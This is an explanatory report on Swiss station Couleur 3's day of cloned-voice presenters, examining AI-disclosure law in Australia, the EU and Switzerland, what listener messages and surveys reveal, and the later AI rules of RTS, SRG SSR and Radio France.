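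No Australian rule required CADA to tell listeners that the voice was not human. ElevenLabs' policy required organisations to "clearly and prominently disclose" to users that they were interacting with an AI agent, but it is debatable whether listening to a recorded voice introduce songs counts as interacting.

Since 1 July 2026, Australian commercial radio stations have had to tell their audience when a synthetic voice hosts a regularly scheduled programme or a news broadcast. The requirement is part of a revised code drafted by the industry. The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), registered the code and announced it in *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026). ACMA's *New commercial radio code now in effect* (2026) calls it the first Australian broadcasting code with provisions on transparency about AI. Synthetic hosts remain legal.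 Samantha Yorke, ACMA's chief AI officer, told an interviewer that the regulator was "not saying you can't do that".

The duty to disclose is light. According to Dudley-Nicholson's *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh*, a station can disclose that a voice is artificial during the programme, on its website or on social media. The code exempts advertisements, weather and traffic reports, and anything on streaming platforms. Simon Kennedy, president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, called it "not close to good enough". One line on Thy's web page would apparently have satisfied the rule, and most of her listeners would probably never have seen it. ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, has said that new regulations may be needed if stations don't voluntarily extend the safeguards to streaming.

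### The law in the EU and Switzerland

The European Union has a broader rule in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The date caused some confusion because the EU had just amended the Act. The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy, notes that the amendments gave organisations more time to meet the rules on high-risk AI but did not delay the main transparency duties. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, those duties cover areas including interactive AI, synthetic content and deepfakes.

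Article 50 requires the company that supplies an AI system to mark synthetic output so that software can recognise it. Suppliers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Cobalt. The organisation that uses the system must clearly disclose deepfakes to the public. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The cloned voices of five presenters, saying things the presenters never said, would almost certainly meet that definition.

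The Act would give a comedy station some leeway. For evidently creative or satirical works, the user only has to disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A joking reminder could meet that test if listeners understood it. A separate duty covers AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, so it wouldn't apply to jokes between songs. It also doesn't apply to text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility.

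Timing would be a bigger difficulty for Couleur 3. Article 50 requires that people be informed no later than their first exposure to the content. An announcement at noon would clearly fail for a show that began at 6 a.m. Reminders every 20 minutes are harder to judge, because the Act doesn't define first exposure for someone who tunes in halfway through a programme. If it means the moment that person hears the clone, the station would need a notice with nearly every spoken link. A regulator might accept a notice at the start of each show plus regular reminders, which would be much easier to manage.

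Switzerland is not in the EU, but the AI Act can apply to organisations outside the EU when people inside it use the AI's output. Couleur 3 has a website, and France is a few kilometres from Geneva, so people in France could hear a repeat of the experiment, which might then fall under the Act. It is unclear how far regulators would pursue a Swiss comedy station over its listeners in France.

Swiss law has no equivalent of Article 50. The Radio and Television Act requires programmes with informational content to present facts fairly, so that the audience can form its own opinion. This rule would matter for a cloned newsreader reading a believable bulletin, but much less for a cloned comedian. In November 2023, about six months after the broadcast, the federal data protection commissioner said that existing law requires deepfakes of identifiable people to be clearly recognisable as such. This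 is the commissioner's interpretation, not a court ruling, and data protection law mainly protects the person copied.

The Federal Council has asked for a bill by the end of 2026 that is meant to cover transparency, but parliament would still have to pass it. Couleur 3's clearest obligation comes from its parent company, SRG SSR, which requires its staff to label AI-generated content. The Swiss Times reported this requirement in *SRG sets out principles for the use of artificial intelligence* (2024), a year after the experiment.

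## What the listeners' messages can and cannot show

Couleur 3 asked its audience to react and received several hundred messages. Listeners sent them by WhatsApp, according to Radio Ink, and through social media, according to *Station Went AI For A Day*. The messages are almost the only evidence of what the audience thought, and RTS appears to have published no more than a few.

### What the station reported

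Multone told Keaten that 90% of the messages made roughly the same point: "It's cool, but there's a human element missing." He said listeners could sense the robots and found fewer surprises and less personality. Many messages read "Give us back our humans!", which he thought was great.

Multone's 90% is best treated as a manager's impression that most listeners who wrote in admired the experiment but missed the presenters. It can't be an exact count, because someone who writes only "Give us back our humans!" hasn't called anything cool. Multone either included those messages anyway or was speaking loosely. He also gave the figure very early, since Keaten's story describes Friday's on-air discussion as still to come, so the station had little time to count carefully.

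RTS quoted some of the messages in a statement. One listener marvelled at what the tool could do, and another said it definitely didn't replace a human. Some admitted that they had thought it was the usual programme until they heard the reminder. One wrote, "I sometimes got tricked", but found something weird about the broadcast and thought the jokes were flat.

The reports of these messages overlap. Radio Ink quotes "It's amazing what we manage to do with this tool", while *Station Went AI For A Day* quotes "It's impressive what we can do with this tool". These are almost certainly two translations of one French message. Keaten's stumped listener may likewise be the one who got tricked. So the public has seen perhaps half a dozen messages out of several hundred, and RTS probably chose most of them, though it included some unflattering ones.

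The listener who called the day a waste of time for a publicly funded station wasn't complaining about how it sounded, so funnier jokes might not have helped. The complaint may not have been mainly about AI either. In a 2018 referendum, 28% of Swiss voters supported abolishing the licence fee, so Couleur 3 probably has some listeners who would object to paying for any stunt. The critic had a point, since the day cost much more than a normal one, but nobody knows how many other listeners agreed.

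In 2024 Multone described the main feedback differently. He told the Reuters Institute that listeners said they wanted a companion, a human who made them laugh. Better software might supply the missing surprises and personality, but not human company. Separate counts of those two complaints would give the station's presenters a better idea of how much to worry about improvements in AI since then, but neither RTS nor anyone else seems to have published such an analysis.

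RTS doesn't appear to have released audience figures for 27 April either. Mediapulse's wristwatch panel would have been too small to show much about a single day. Even Couleur 3's average weekday audience over six months had a margin of error of about 12% in either direction, so a 5% drop in listeners that day could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Who writes to a radio station

Even 500 messages, each from a different person, would come from only about 0.35% of the station's average weekday audience. People who felt strongly or who enjoy texting the studio were more likely to write than people who didn't care. Those who disliked the broadcast most may have switched to another station without writing.

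The reminder announced that merciless digital doubles had taken over, which probably influenced the replies too. Some of the listeners who wrote "Give us back our humans!" were probably playing along, as fans of a comedy station might. People also tend to repeat a good line on social media, where they can see one another's comments.

Most listeners who wrote in probably knew about the clones by then, and it is easy to sense that a voice is artificial after hearing on air that it is. The messages from people who admitted mistaking the clones for the presenters are more informative, because they show that the imitation fooled at least some of the audience. More listeners were probably fooled than the messages suggest, since anyone who missed every reminder had no reason to write about AI.

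The station also counted the messages itself, and the result suited Multone, who had promised his staff that he wasn't trying to replace them. That interest could have influenced the count even if he was honest. "Cool, but there's a human element missing" is a broad category that could include a delighted listener with one reservation or an annoyed one being polite. The station could have asked two outsiders to sort the messages separately and then compared their results, which would have taken them about a day.

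The messages could differ from the opinions of the whole audience. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 people heard some of the broadcast, and that people with certain opinions were more likely to write in than others.

| Opinion (invented figures) | Listeners | Chance of writing in | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't much care | 90,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 30 |
| Impressed, but miss the humans | 9,000 | 1 in 20 | 450 |
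| Simply delighted or simply annoyed | 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 20 |

The station gets 500 messages, and 90% of them express admiration but ask for the human element, yet 90% of the audience doesn't much care. The station could have received the same messages if 90,000 listeners had missed the humans and every listener had had a 1 in 200 chance of writing.

More generally, if people with a certain opinion are k times as likely to write as everyone else, and a share s of the messages express that opinion, then the share of the audience holding it is s ÷ (s + k(1 − s)). When s is 0.9, that share is 90% if k is 1, 47% if k is 10 and 8% if k is 100. In the invented example, k is 91. Nobody knows what k was at Couleur 3, so the 90% figure is very weak evidence about the audience as a whole.

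The broadcast also lasted only one day. Curiosity may have kept some people listening to a programme they would have abandoned within a week. Others might have stopped noticing the clones after a few days, as people get used to a new presenter.

### Noticing, minding and leaving

Some of Multone's own listeners had been fooled by the clones, although he said in 2024 that people could still feel whether they were listening to a human, "at least for now". Listeners who noticed the clones didn't necessarily mind them. The day combined three separate questions: whether listeners can tell a clone from a human, whether they mind, and whether they would stop listening.

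Someone might recognise a clone at once and enjoy it, or object to it on principle but keep the radio on for the music. Someone else might suspect nothing, find the links a little dull and switch to a rival station. Couleur 3 would lose that listener without receiving a message about AI.

Couleur 3 could have investigated all three questions through its online stream, which, unlike FM, can send different audio to different listeners. The station could have recruited volunteers and randomly given each of them one of three versions of a show: the real presenter, the clone without an announcement, or the clone with a clear announcement. Each version would have had the same songs in the same order at the same time of day, with spoken links of equal length on the same subjects, so that reactions to the music or the subjects weren't mistaken for reactions to the presenter.

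The main measure would be how long people listened, because it shows what they did and not just what they said. Suppose, again with invented figures, that volunteers listened for an average of 30 minutes to the real presenter, 28 to the unannounced clone and 24 to the announced one. The clone's voice and scripts would have shortened listening by two minutes, and telling people about the clone would have shortened it by another four. Better software might recover the two minutes, but probably not the four.

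Listening time is also an imperfect measure, because a radio can be on with nobody listening. A short questionnaire afterwards would therefore ask whether people had noticed anything odd and whether they minded. People who heard the real presenter would have to answer it too, because some people mistake human voices for artificial ones.

The station would need a lot of volunteers because listening times vary so much. A common rule for comparing two groups is to have about 16 × (σ ÷ δ)² people in each, where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely listening times vary, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level. If σ were 40 minutes and δ were 3 minutes, each group would need about 2,800 people, or about 8,500 for all three versions.

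Comparing each volunteer with themselves would require far fewer volunteers. If the same people heard two versions in different weeks, and their listening times in the two weeks had a correlation of 0.7, about 850 people would be enough to compare the two versions. They would have to hear the unannounced clone before the announced one, because the announcement would reveal that the voice was cloned. The experiment should also last several weeks so that the novelty can wear off.

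The unannounced version is the hardest to justify because the station would have to use its presenters' voices to mislead people who trust it. Without that version, though, the station couldn't separate a dislike of how the clone sounds from a dislike of the idea. The presenters would have to agree specifically to this use of their voices. Volunteer listeners could agree in advance that some hours might contain synthetic voices, and the station could tell them afterwards which hours did.

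Asking for consent would distort the results somewhat. Volunteers who know that a voice may be artificial will listen more suspiciously than the general public, so they will probably catch more clones and doubt more real presenters. That distortion is better than secretly testing the station's ordinary audience.

CADA's months of broadcasts with Thy were close to an unannounced trial, but nobody asked the listeners, and the station had no matched show with a human host for comparison.

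### TOPradio's six hours

TOPradio, a commercial broadcaster in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, tried an AI presenter three years after Couleur 3's experiment. RedTech's *TOPradio test suggests AI still lacks radio’s human touch* describes a six-hour show, "TOPibiza 100", on the digital channel TOP2. The AI presenter was named Annelies Impe, apparently a play on the initials A.I.

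RedTech dates the broadcast to Friday 14 May, but 14 May 2026 was a Thursday. It was also Ascension Day, a public holiday in Belgium, which would have been a natural day for a long special show. RedTech is therefore slightly more likely to have got the weekday wrong than the date, though the station could have broadcast the show on Friday 15 May, when many Belgians take a long weekend.

The audience was probably small. TOP (2025), a press release on Belgium's official listening figures, puts the broadcaster's weekly audience at around 240,000. TOP2, which the broadcaster launched that year, had only about 21,000 weekly listeners, and most of them would not have been listening on any one afternoon.

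RedTech reports that many TOPradio listeners did not immediately notice the difference from an ordinary show, but that some missed spontaneity, personality and human warmth. The article gives no numbers and doesn't say how or when the station told its audience about the AI. TOPradio's evidence therefore has much the same weaknesses as Couleur 3's, although the software was three years newer.

The similar complaints are still interesting because Annelies Impe seems to have been an invented character, so TOPradio's listeners had no original presenter to compare her with. Couleur 3's listeners had known the cloned presenters for years and might have missed their habits. If TOPradio's listeners also found Impe cold, imperfect copying may not have been the only problem at Couleur 3.

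Stephan Vanden Berghe, TOPradio's station manager, said the voice's tone changed subtly, which made the presenter less recognisable and less credible than a live one. He also said small differences in pronunciation became more noticeable over longer stretches of speech. The voice did at least sound Flemish rather than like someone from the Netherlands. He concluded that AI would not replace DJs soon but was becoming more useful for commercials.

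TOPradio wanted to know whether AI could present overnight, when the alternative was non-stop music, so the relevant comparison is between an AI presenter and no presenter. A listener who would rather hear a human at 3 p.m. might still welcome Annelies Impe at 3 a.m., or might prefer the songs without her. An afternoon broadcast couldn't settle that, because the night audience is different and listens for different reasons. Vanden Berghe called the test successful and said the station planned more.

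### What people tell researchers

Surveys avoid the biggest problem with the messages because researchers choose whom to ask and can include people who would never write to a radio station. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only 19% were comfortable with news organisations using artificial presenters or authors, compared with 55% for using AI to correct spelling and grammar, 53% for translation and 30% for rewriting stories for different audiences.

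The other 81% presumably include people with no strong view, so not all of them objected to artificial presenters. YouGov used quotas to match each country's population, but online panels still contain too many educated and politically active people. The researchers therefore treat differences of two percentage points or less as meaningless. The gap between presenters and spelling is far larger than that.

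Respondents to the same survey were much more comfortable with news when humans were more involved in making it: 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI under human oversight, 43% with news led by a human with some help from AI, and 62% with news made entirely by humans. Couleur 3's staff read every script, so its broadcast was not made entirely by AI. But listeners may not have assumed that anyone was checking, as only 33% of respondents thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it.

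Attitudes had hardly changed a year later. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway, but not Switzerland. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports that 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 19% when humans provided some oversight. The 2025 figure for artificial presenters was also 19%, but the survey question was different. Discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion, which are closer to a radio personality's work than a plain news report is.

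*Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds* (Coats, 2026) notes that the 12% had not changed since 2024. Over the same period, weekly use of AI systems in the six original countries rose from 18% to 51%, according to the 2025 report and *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026). If people disliked AI-made news only because they weren't used to AI, more of them should have become comfortable with it by now. They may want different things from a tool they control and from a news organisation they rely on.

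All these questions were about news. People who don't want a machine to report on a war may be happy for one to announce a fictional ban on spaceships, so the figures probably overstate the resistance to a day of comedy and music.

Podcast surveys are closer to entertainment radio. Talkers reports that in the Edison survey about favourite podcast hosts, about a third of respondents also said they would feel upset and 32% sceptical. *Two-Thirds of US Podcast Fans Would Sour on an AI Host Swap* (Coats, 2026) notes that the respondents were American. A separate study by the research company Sounds Profitable found that most podcast consumers reject AI-generated hosts, although 30% had used AI to discover podcasts. *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (Podnews, 2026) reports that they clearly distinguish between AI that helps make a programme and AI that replaces its creator.

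Many people who answer such questions have to imagine what an AI host would be like. Coats reports another Sounds Profitable finding, that only 10% of people who had listened to AM or FM radio in the past month said they had come across fully AI-generated content there, the lowest figure for any of the 17 media in the study. Some of the other 90% may have heard an AI voice without realising it.

The blind test of AI and human voiceovers came closer to measuring how people react to real sound. According to the headline of Coats' article about the test, most listeners were unbothered by AI voices on air, which seems to contradict the podcast surveys. One likely reason is that listeners usually don't know the person behind a voiceover, such as the voice in an advert, while Edison asked about losing a favourite host. Couleur 3 cloned familiar presenters, so its listeners' feelings were probably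 closer to those of the podcast fans.

People who say they would feel deceived or upset may keep listening, especially if they like the music or have the station on out of habit, while others who say they don't mind may gradually listen less. None of the stations that tried AI presenters appears to have published listening times for comparable hours hosted by humans and by AI, so it is unknown how many listeners Couleur 3 would have lost if the clones had stayed.

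## The rules the broadcaster wrote afterwards

On 9 May 2023, twelve days after the broadcast, RTS's management board approved a charter on AI in editorial work. The charter ruled out most uses of cloned voices on air, with an exception that would have fit a broadcast like Couleur 3's.

### The charter of May 2023

RTS's *Charte concernant l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle dans la production de contenus éditoriaux* covers cloned voices and video avatars in one paragraph. For the time being, RTS would use cloning only in strictly internal experiments. In exceptional cases it might put a clone on air, but only to prompt questions and reflection about cloning, and it would clearly tell the audience. RTS's reason was that cloning can confuse and deceive people, and a public broadcaster depends on their trust.

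RTS also promised not to publish any text that AI had even partly processed without human supervision, a condition Couleur 3 had already met. It banned AI-generated images altogether because of bias and copyright problems. The charter has no clause on music, although the copyright objection applies equally to AI-generated songs, and Couleur 3 had broadcast some less than two weeks earlier.

There is no evidence that the experiment caused the charter. RTS didn't mention Couleur 3 in it and presented it as a response to the changes AI was bringing to the media in general. Twelve days is also very little time for a large broadcaster to draft a charter, discuss it and get it through a management board, so work on it had probably started before 27 April, perhaps while the station was still preparing its clones.

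When the Reuters Institute asked Multone in 2024 how the station had dealt with AI since the broadcast, he mentioned guidelines for the station and the wider group, but he didn't say that the experiment had led to them either.

Still, the experiment may well have influenced the exception. RTS's director had defended the broadcast in public, so the board knew about it, and few other programmes would have needed permission to clone voices on air to make people think about cloning.

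### From three principles to binding regulations

SRG SSR, the parent company, then issued three short principles for all its regional broadcasters in January 2024. Under the *Principes IA nationaux SSR* (2024), humans remain responsible for any use of AI, staff must label published content that is mainly AI-generated, and nobody may enter personal data, copyrighted material or business secrets into unapproved tools. The Swiss Times reported the principles on 25 April 2024, the day SRG SSR posted them on X.

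The principles don't specifically cover cloning, and they leave the details of labelling to the regional broadcasters. So Couleur 3 presumably still had to follow RTS's charter on clones until SRG SSR replaced both documents in 2026.

SRG SSR's executive board adopted the replacement, a set of detailed regulations, on 21 April 2026. They took effect on 1 June and, according to SRG SSR's *Using artificial intelligence*, are binding on all employees. The Data & AI Business department must review them at least every six months.

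The regulations prohibit cloning a real person's voice except in satire and in editorial content about AI. SRG SSR's examples of banned uses include dubbing someone's videos into another language with a clone of their voice and using a television presenter's voice for a chatbot. The ban applies even if the presenter is willing. Synthetic voices that don't copy a real person may read articles aloud, describe pictures for blind viewers or dub programmes, as long as they don't mislead the audience and the broadcaster labels them.

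For a comedy station, these rules are looser in one respect than the 2023 charter. RTS had allowed clones on air only to prompt reflection on the subject, and always with a clear notice. Couleur 3 may now clone a voice purely for satire, and it doesn't have to label the clone within the original programme. If the station later posts the sketch as a separate clip, it must label the clip, because people who see it on social media may not realise it's a joke.

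SRG SSR most likely corrected its translations of the regulations without changing the rules. Its September 2026 copies include instructions on labelling clones and AI-generated music that are missing from its June copies in English and French (*Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle à la SSR*). But a June copy of the German text, *Reglement zur Nutzung Künstlicher Intelligenz in der SRG*, already had both instructions. The June and September English copies also give the same dates for adoption and entry into force.

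The correction still mattered to staff at Couleur 3, who would normally read the French text. The June version required labels on all synthetic voices and exempted satire only for pictures and video, so anyone following it closely would have labelled every cloned voice used for comedy. The September version makes clear that satire in its original programme is exempt.

The September English version says that AI-generated jingles must be labelled, but the German and Italian versions say they don't need a label, and the French version says they don't necessarily need one. The "must" in the English version is almost certainly a translation mistake.

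The Swiss media industry also adopted a code of conduct on AI on 7 May 2026, according to Bluewin's *Swiss media adopt a code of conduct on AI*. SRG SSR helped to write it. Sperlich, in *Swiss media industry adopts AI code*, reports that the public must be able to recognise text, images and audio that are entirely AI-generated or that nobody reviewed before publication. Media companies are due to put the code into practice by the end of 2026.

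The code also gives listeners a way to complain, which SRG SSR's regulations don't. Swissinfo's *Swiss media adopts AI code of conduct* explains that people complain first to the company, and that an independent ombudsman handles serious or unresolved cases. A listener who suspected an unannounced clone could therefore complain to someone outside the station.

### The 2023 broadcast under the 2026 rules

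The 2026 regulations show what Couleur 3 would have to change to repeat the day, though it can't have broken them in April 2023, before they existed. What it would have to change depends largely on when listeners learned about the clones. Keaten reported reminders every 20 minutes, while Multone remembered an announcement at noon. The table applies the regulations to both accounts and assumes that the reminders Keaten reported began at 6 a.m.

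| Part of the broadcast | Reminders from 6 a.m. | Announcement at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices between songs | Passes, with a plainer reminder | Fails until noon |
| News from 2070 | Passes as satire, if kept away from real news | Probably passes, on the same condition |
| Songs the station made with AI | Passes, if the reminder mentions them | Fails until noon |
| Existing songs chosen by AI | Passes | Passes |
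| Machine-written scripts | Passes, because people read them first | Passes, for the same reason |
| Test involving the public | Passes, after a risk assessment | Fails until noon |

If a station presents a whole day of cloned voices as an experiment with AI from the start, it can reasonably call the day editorial content about AI, even though a cloned voice introducing a record isn't talking about AI. SRG SSR sets no time limit on its exception for such content, though a cautious manager might accept a two-hour show more readily than a thirteen-hour one.

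Content about AI needs a label, but the regulations don't specify how often a radio station has to repeat the label. The reminder that Keaten quoted would need rewriting in any case, because it left listeners to work out what was real and what was fake, and SRG SSR wants no doubt about whether content is authentic.

If the station kept quiet until noon, listeners had no label and no way of knowing that the programme was about AI. Satire needs no label in its original programme, but it has to be clearly identifiable, and some listeners took the clones for the usual presenters. The regulations also rule out synthetic audio that people could mistake for real recordings. The cloned voices would therefore break the rules for six of the thirteen hours, and an announcement at noon wouldn't reach listeners who had already switched off.

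Timing matters least for the bulletins, because a ban on spaceship flights over Geneva is as obviously invented at 7 a.m. as at 1 p.m. Cloned voices reading such items could count as satire and go without a label. It would be safer to leave out the item about an underwater restaurant in Lake Zurich, which is less obviously invented.

A bigger risk comes from the rule that satire and fiction must not appear in the immediate context of factual reporting. It isn't known whether Couleur 3 also carried real news that day. If a human newsreader had followed the spoof bulletin with a real one, the station would probably have broken this rule no matter when it made its announcement.

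SRG SSR doesn't make AI songs for its normal music rotation, but it allows them in satire and for editorial purposes such as a programme about AI music. A day openly devoted to AI should qualify. The station would also have to label any music it can identify as AI-generated, including songs it made itself. The reminder, as Keaten quoted it, mentioned the presenters' digital doubles and its own robot-written text but not the songs, so it would need to mention them too.

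Under Multone's version, the songs would comply least with the regulations. The station played AI-sung songs in the morning and existing recordings in the afternoon. An announcement at noon would have come as the AI songs were ending, so listeners might have heard all of them without a label. The afternoon's music doesn't have this problem, because the regulations don't stop software from choosing records.

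Text that goes through the normal editorial check needs no AI label, so the day's scripts would comply with or without one. Their preparation would be harder to reconcile with the rules, because staff may not upload scripts, copyrighted work or personal data to unapproved AI services, and voices count as personal data under the regulations. In 2023 the team gave presenters' columns to text generators and had Respeecher clone their voices. A team doing this in 2026 would need approved tools, and the cloning system would need a data protection assessment before anyone used it. It isn't publicly known whether RTS carried out a comparable check in 2023.

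SRG SSR encourages experiments with AI but wants them in closed, controlled environments. Before a test in which the public interacts with the AI, staff must assess the risks. They must also clearly identify it as a test, take extra care with personal data and analyse the results. Its examples of such tests are chatbots and other systems that hold a dialogue. Couleur 3's listeners couldn't talk to the clones, so a manager might argue that a broadcast isn't this kind of test.

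That argument is risky, because thirteen hours on public radio isn't a closed experiment either. The station would do better to follow the rules for public tests, which would require it to tell listeners about the test from the start. It would also need a better analysis of the messages than an early estimate that 90% of them made roughly the same point.

RTS's own charter would give much the same result. It requires a clear notice, which regular reminders could have provided. Six hours without a reminder could not have met that requirement.

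### Radio France's exceptions

Radio France, the French national public radio broadcaster, issued its own rules on synthetic voices on 20 April 2026, the day before SRG SSR's board adopted its regulations. In *Voix et audio de synthèse* (2026), an annex to its AI charter, Radio France bars synthetic voices that could replace the vocal identity of its journalists, producers, presenters or guests.

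Radio France lets staff explore synthetic audio only when it is necessary to keep public services running and the usual means have reached their limits. It strictly defines these uses and assesses each one separately, including its effects on employees' work. Anyone whose voice it clones must consent under a contract, and it tells the public if it deploys the technology. It consults its committee on the honesty, independence and pluralism of its programmes about how to apply the annex, and an internal steering committee can rule on disputed uses.

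SRG SSR's exceptions depend on what a programme is about, while Radio France's depend on whether the broadcaster needs the technology, so the two can reach opposite decisions on the same proposal. For example, a presenter who has lost her voice through illness might want a clone to read her weekly column. Radio France could consider it if it thought the service was at risk, but SRG SSR would have to refuse unless the column was satire or about AI. SRG SSR could accept a comic clone of a colleague, but the idea would have little chance at Radio France because no public service would depend on it.

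Couleur 3's experiment would probably break Radio France's 2026 annex even with reminders from 6 a.m., because the clones replaced five presenters for a day when the station had people available to present. It might have had a better case under the *Annexe à la Charte d'engagements et d'usages de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), which banned content made from scratch by AI but made an exception for teaching people about AI under human supervision. The 2026 annex doesn't explicitly withdraw that exception, but the station would have had to persuade Radio France that thirteen hours of music and jokes taught people about AI.

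Radio France is already using some of this technology. Its May 2026 list of tools in production includes Odia, which supplies synthetic and cloned voices, and ReadSpeaker, which reads written content aloud. Radio France was also testing ElevenLabs for voices and Suno and Udio for music. In March 2025, it had listed ElevenLabs as being tested and no voice generator as in production. The 2026 list doesn't show whether Radio France has put any cloned voice on air, since Odia also makes ordinary synthetic ones.

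Other public broadcasters also allow some synthetic speech. France Médias Monde (2025), which runs France's international stations, allows synthetic voices to read text for accessibility. The *KI-Guidelines* (2026) of ORF, the Austrian public broadcaster, sort uses of AI with a traffic-light system. An earlier revision, in October 2025, changed how ORF decides amber cases, which include experiments with AI voices.

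### A near-ban or permitted uses?

The main argument for a near-ban is that listeners can understand it. If a station never clones its presenters outside satire and programmes about AI, listeners don't have to wonder whether a presenter's voice is real. A longer list of permitted uses would weaken that assurance even if the station labelled every clone, because radio listeners often miss labels. Convincing clones may also make people doubt real voices, as Lavan and colleagues suggested.

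A ban on cloning voices for routine work also protects staff who would find it hard to refuse their employer, because the employer then has no reason to ask.

Budget cuts make this protection more important. La Télé's *La RTS supprimera 25 postes en équivalent plein temps en 2027* (2026) reports that RTS plans to save 8.1 million francs in 2027 and cut the equivalent of 25 full-time posts. SRG SSR as a whole aims to save about 270 million francs by 2029. Its regulations list greater efficiency among the legitimate reasons for using AI, so without a specific ban a manager could justify a cloned weekend presenter on those grounds. There is no sign that RTS has considered this, but it is better to have the ban in place before anyone proposes a cloned presenter.

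Radio France's test of necessity could weaken under the same pressure. After a round of job cuts, even an ordinary Sunday evening might meet the condition that "the usual means have reached their limits". Radio France's committees and its assessments of employees' work are meant to prevent this, but they depend on people refusing a cheaper option.

Accessibility is often the strongest argument for synthetic voices, but it isn't a strong argument for cloning, because a blind listener needs an article read in a clear voice, not necessarily a well-known presenter's. Radio France's main AI charter lists reading content aloud, audio description and translation among the ways AI can widen access. SRG SSR allows most of these uses with synthetic voices that copy nobody.

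The ban also covers translation, where SRG SSR loses more by it. The broadcaster works in all four of Switzerland's national languages, and a cloned voice could let a reporter from Lausanne speak to viewers in Zurich in German while sounding like herself. With a contract, a translator's check and a label, this would deceive few people and wouldn't replace presenters in their usual work, though it might take work from the people who currently voice translations.

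The near-ban is still the better starting point for a public broadcaster that is cutting jobs, because adding a specific exception for translation later is easier than withdrawing a broad permission once programmes depend on it. But SRG SSR should copy Radio France's requirement for a contract. SRG SSR's own cloning rule doesn't mention consent, which is left to its general instruction to respect personality rights and data protection. This matters particularly to presenters at Couleur 3, because a comedy station could use the satire exception every week.

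### How RTS uses AI off air

RTS kept using AI after restricting clones. In the 2024 interview, Multone said it helped with live transcription and with tagging content with keywords so that people can find it. He valued AI for speeding up work and doing tasks that staff had no time for.

He also wanted a personal feed that would give people everything the broadcaster made on the subjects they chose, such as only politics and hip hop. That would require good tags on thousands of items, so the tagging would be useful beyond the archive. The feed wasn't ready in 2024, and there is no public confirmation that RTS has launched it since.

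Multone said a human would check everything that AI made for these tasks. This is realistic for tags but difficult for live transcription, which is useful only if the words appear within seconds. SRG SSR's 2026 regulations address this by allowing a person to supervise an automatic system continuously instead of checking every result. Viewers must be told when software produces the subtitles, and in news programmes a person must stay involved until the software is nearly as good as a human subtitler.
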